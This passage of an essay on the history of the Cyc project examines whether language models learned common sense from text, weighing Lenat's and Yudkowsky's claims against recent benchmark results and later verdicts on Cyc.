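Cyc had over 500 modules in 2004 and over 1,100 by 2023, so their number roughly doubled while the store, on Tsai's estimate, grew about fourteenfold. This is evidence against the idea that searching must become unmanageable as knowledge accumulates. But Cycorp's staff had to write the modules in addition to the knowledge. When a new application ran too slowly, they showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how the experts avoided so many steps, and often wrote a new module from the reply. Lenat had told Dreyfus's side that people's shortcuts were just more knowledge to add, but in practice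 many of them became program code.

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, a last resort that could in principle work with any assertion in the store. Lenat disclosed in 2023 that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. His staff found that this had been happening for decades, so around 2013 they quietly switched it off. The only effect he noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Since then, an assertion that none of the modules can use has contributed nothing to Cyc's answers, and making it useful takes a programmer as well as an ontologist.

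## Whether common sense could be learned without being written down

Entering common sense by hand was worthwhile only if a machine couldn't acquire it more easily. Around 2000 Lenat was sure that it couldn't, because a program would have to know a great deal before it could learn by reading. Yudkowsky thought that concepts depended on sensory machinery, which reading would not provide. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since provided a test of both claims, because they get most of their knowledge from text rather than from facts and rules entered by hand.

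### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. To train it, engineers collect a vast amount of text and run a program that repeats three steps:

1. It gives the network a passage with the next word hidden, and the network calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
2. It looks up how much probability the network gave to the word that really came next.
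3. It changes the numbers very slightly, in whichever direction would have made that probability higher.

Suppose the passage is "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", and the next word is "shattered". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an untrained network might give "shattered" a chance of 1 in 50,000, and a good one might give it 1 in 2:

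```
−log₂(1/50,000) ≈ 15.6
−log₂(1/2)      = 1
```

To predict the next words accurately both when a woman in a sentence drops a glass and when she drops a cushion, the network has to treat glasses and cushions differently. It learns the difference from thousands of sentences about dropped plates, phones and eggs, without anyone writing a rule about it.

Lenat had doubted that common sense could be learned from text, because people don't bother to write it down. He and Marcus were still making this argument in 2023. Their example was whether people believe that cats can breathe. A web search brings up millions of pages on related questions, but none on that one. But people do write about cats that choke, drown, or breathe in someone's face, and a network that treats cats as breathing animals will predict those sentences better than one that doesn't. Cycorp's staff found many of their assertions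 by working out what the writers of ordinary sentences had assumed, so the text must have contained evidence of those assumptions.

Developers then train the model further on sample answers written by people and on people's ratings of its replies. The writing and rating are also done by hand, but they mostly shape how the model responds and involve nothing like a catalogue of everyday facts.

A language model is unlike either design from 2000. In Cyc, someone can find, read and delete the assertion that you have to be awake to eat, but a language model has no such entry because its knowledge about eating is spread over numbers it also uses for other things. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write the senses and the system to form its concepts from them. A model that learns only from text starts instead with sentences, which are near the top of his five levels, and training produces whatever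 lies beneath them.

### How well the models do on easy questions

Language models in 2023 made some obvious mistakes. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether skateboard wheels that weren't round would work as well as round ones.

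Models have improved a great deal since then. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about objects in space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its makers designed it to show that ordinary people still beat the best models. The nine people who took it averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The makers have now crossed out the claim on their website that people outperform every model they tested. Nine people is a small sample, so the safest conclusion is that the best models are about level with people on these questions.

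A model can still get a question right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions.

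Part of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors come at random, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is:

```
0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89
```

People would lose points in the same way. The exam is also harder for models than everyday use would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But weaker models did much worse, and some were consistent on fewer than a fifth of the groups.

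Only 16 of the exam's 544 questions belong to its category for common sense and physical reasoning, and another eight are about cause and effect. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. If the same share holds for the five best models, all other kinds of error made up at most about 1 percent of their answers.

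Models do much worse on tests that consist entirely of pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 puzzles, such as counting the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent. Stronger models have come out since, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions, still found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

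Miscounting the regions of a drawing doesn't necessarily show a lack of common sense. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is more useful here because it separates the causes of failure. It records 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks, or about two-thirds of all attempts if each model tried each task once. In 53 percent of the failures, the model misperceived something plainly in the picture. Only 5 percent were errors of logic, while 41 percent involved things the picture implied but didn't show, such as what had just happened, how many objects were behind an obstacle, or why someone was behaving in a certain way.

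That last group is very close to what Lenat meant by common sense, so the models still have real gaps in it, at least when they have to start from a picture. They might do better if someone described the scene in words. *Lost in Perception* (2026) reports a test of this kind on older models, using physics and geometry problems. When the models got accurate captions that corrected what they had misperceived, they solved a substantial share of the problems they had previously failed, though not all.

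### What is left of Lenat's claim

Lenat was wrong that a machine needs a hand-written base before it can learn from text. Language models started without one and acquired much broader everyday knowledge than Cyc. He was also wrong that statistics about words could never show whether the police or the demonstrators feared violence, although he was probably thinking of much simpler statistics than those a neural network can learn.

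But he had also argued that a machine that knows little will learn slowly, and this has held up surprisingly well. Lenat and Marcus put the amount of text on the internet at ten trillion sentences, of which language models train on some fraction. To read all of it in eighty years without sleeping, a person would have to get through:

```
10¹³ / (80 × 365 × 24 × 3,600) ≈ 4,000 sentences per second
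```

Even a thousandth of that amount would be four sentences a second, day and night, and children learn about cats and glasses from far less. Learning from nothing is slow, but computers became fast enough that this didn't matter. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had claimed only that typing in knowledge was the quickest route *for the 1980s*. That may well have been true, but Lenat mistakenly kept acting on it for another three decades.

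### What is left of Yudkowsky's

Later evidence has also counted against Yudkowsky's claim. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned only from text. It had no visual system and no typical image of a ball, yet it could write sensibly about balls. This shouldn't have been possible if concepts must consist of sensory patterns.

Today's models also learn from images, so their high scores don't show that text alone is enough to learn common sense. Lenat and Marcus already described models as trained on "texts and images" in 2023. Images may have improved the models' everyday reasoning, but none of these studies compares the same model trained with and without them.

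It is much less likely that the models get their concepts from images. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a mind builds the concept of a mug out of what it sees, so you'd expect a model to be at least as good at seeing mugs as at reasoning about them. In the results, the models were worse at seeing than at reasoning. The caption experiment also suggests that a model can often reason correctly about something it has failed to see if someone tells it what is there.

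Yudkowsky's view that a bare token isn't enough has held up better. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers that changes with the words around it, so "pen" gets different numbers in a sentence about sheep than in one about ink. There is a great deal beneath the symbols, as he said there had to be, but the model learned it from text rather than getting it from a sense designed by programmers. The models are also weak at tracing lines and counting regions, the sort of task for which he thought a mind needs a picture.

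### Lenat's last position

Lenat spent some of his last months writing a response to language models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that he and Lenat had a sprawling manuscript of nearly 40,000 words when Lenat fell ill. Lenat then wrote a shorter paper, which Marcus helped to polish. It came out on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat died.

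Lenat and Marcus's main objection is that training makes a language model's answers plausible but doesn't ensure they are correct. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising claim, it cited an article in a real journal by people who had published there, but the article didn't exist. Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that an AI would need before anyone could trust it where errors have serious consequences, including tracing its answers back to the original sources, weighing arguments for and against, and identifying gaps in its knowledge.

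They say Cyc can do much of this. Asked whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc can infer "yes" from a handful of default rules: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and happy people smile. Anyone who doubts the answer can inspect each rule and see who entered it. A language model gives the same answer, but its stated reasons may have little to do with how it produced that answer.

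Lenat and Marcus also concede in the paper that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, that Cyc handles English less well than ChatGPT, and that it is often too slow. They do not criticize language models for lacking breadth or speed. Lenat was therefore conceding that a few years of statistical training had produced more breadth than he had managed to give Cyc in four decades.

Kelly and colleagues' results support the complaint about reliability, since even the best models sometimes get one version of a simple question right and another wrong. They support the remedy much less, because a store of logical assertions can't help a model see which mugs are steaming, and most of the remaining errors on the exam are of that kind. Cyc would be more useful for dealing with invented references, where people need to be able to trace a claim to its source.

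### Adding hand-built knowledge to language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could flag a model's false statements, draw further conclusions from a conversation, and supply explanations. It could also generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to publish, for models to train on. A model could translate English into CycL, a step whose difficulty had held Cyc back from reading.

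Lenat and Marcus tried using GPT-3 to translate English into CycL, giving it a question about whether you had touched something blue in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The answer looked right at first and amazed Cyc's staff, but it had the date touching the blue object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus still hoped that repairing such drafts would be easier for Cyc than starting from the English.

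Lenat and Marcus's best example of a working combination used statistics rather than a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a program looked for correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, and found far too many meaningless ones. Cyc then searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and it implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records. This is a sensible division of labour, because the statistics give Cyc specific correlations to explain, but Lenat and Marcus don't report how often it worked.

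Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model with and without Cyc, so there is no good evidence on whether Cyc would help. Most people who liked the general idea have used something else. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses Lenat and Marcus's list but proposes a different logical reasoner, because Cyc is proprietary and complex. John Sowa, who had known Lenat for years and agreed with him on the fundamentals, now works with language models at a company called Permion. Sowa (2026) writes in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* that, unlike Cyc's developers, he and his colleague Arun Majumdar have since 2000 put more emphasis on deriving knowledge from sources than on coding it by hand.

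Formal logic has helped language models in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples of recent progress, a computer-checked advance that AI helped to make on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge's formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge's work is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A model can guess freely in Lean because the checker rejects anything that doesn't follow. Lean also has a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote mostly by hand, so hand-entered knowledge has been useful in this field.

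This is roughly what Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to do, but everyday knowledge is harder to check than mathematics because Cyc's rules hold only by default, while mathematical definitions are exact. If a model's answer about whether someone is smiling differs from Cyc's, Cyc's answer may be wrong.

### Verdicts on Cyc

The best-known verdict on Cyc came earlier, in 2015, when the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis, who was far more sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, thought the wording harsh, but he reported in 2016 that the opinion was fairly common even among specialists in knowledge representation.

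That same year, Lenat said that one reason for a new push to sell Cyc was its "doneness". MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was offering Cyc to banks and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Lenat said that most of what remained to be added concerned particular fields such as finance. But Cyc still did not read by itself or do research, which were the planned next stages.

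Yuxi Liu made the most thorough case against the project in a long history published in 2025, concluding that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Liu collected nearly every figure Cycorp had released and looked for every known customer. The commercial uses Liu could identify were ordinary expert systems, data integration and search, much like what Oracle or IBM would sell. Most of the published papers were about getting knowledge into Cyc, and few were about using it.

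Liu also found a tension in Lenat's last paper. Lenat had always held that understanding English takes common sense, and that a network trained from scratch can't have any. If so, a language model shouldn't be able to turn English into CycL, yet he came to hope that one would. He could have answered that the model would produce only a rough draft, which Cyc would correct. That answer was reasonable given GPT-3's garbled sentence, but it is much weaker now that models can write long formal proofs.

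Liu's evidence about customers is less conclusive, because Cycorp kept so much secret. The history even includes a figure that supports Lenat, who said in a 2019 talk that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's questions had already been in its knowledge base. That would be the kind of reuse he had predicted, but no outsider seems to have checked the figure, and it doesn't show whether a specialised system would have needed those assertions at all.

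Liu's essay drew about 300 comments on the forum Hacker News in April 2025. One commenter had never thought Cyc would lead to anything useful, but expected McCarthy's work on formal contexts to be crucial for fixing language models' mistakes. Another had spent two summers at Cycorp and left convinced that formal logic is a poor model of human thought.

Others have judged Cyc by what it contributed to the field. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Guha, who later worked at Google, said that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives, including ways of representing context and organising hierarchies. He built some of those techniques, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Wolfram called the project a "magnificent experiment" and thought it had shown that capturing the world takes more than logic. Both views are compatible with Liu's, because a project can produce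 useful methods and still fail to achieve its founder's goal.

Cycorp is still in business in Austin. It sells Cyc as "Machine Reasoning AI" for uses such as running hospitals and supply chains. In early 2026 it was advertising that Cyc could produce arguments of hundreds or even thousands of steps. *Cycorp Company*, a business-directory profile, lists patient-care and hospital-operations products that American hospitals license. At a 2018 meeting of people who had built expert systems in the 1980s, Cycorp's representative called the company "the last surviving large expert system company".
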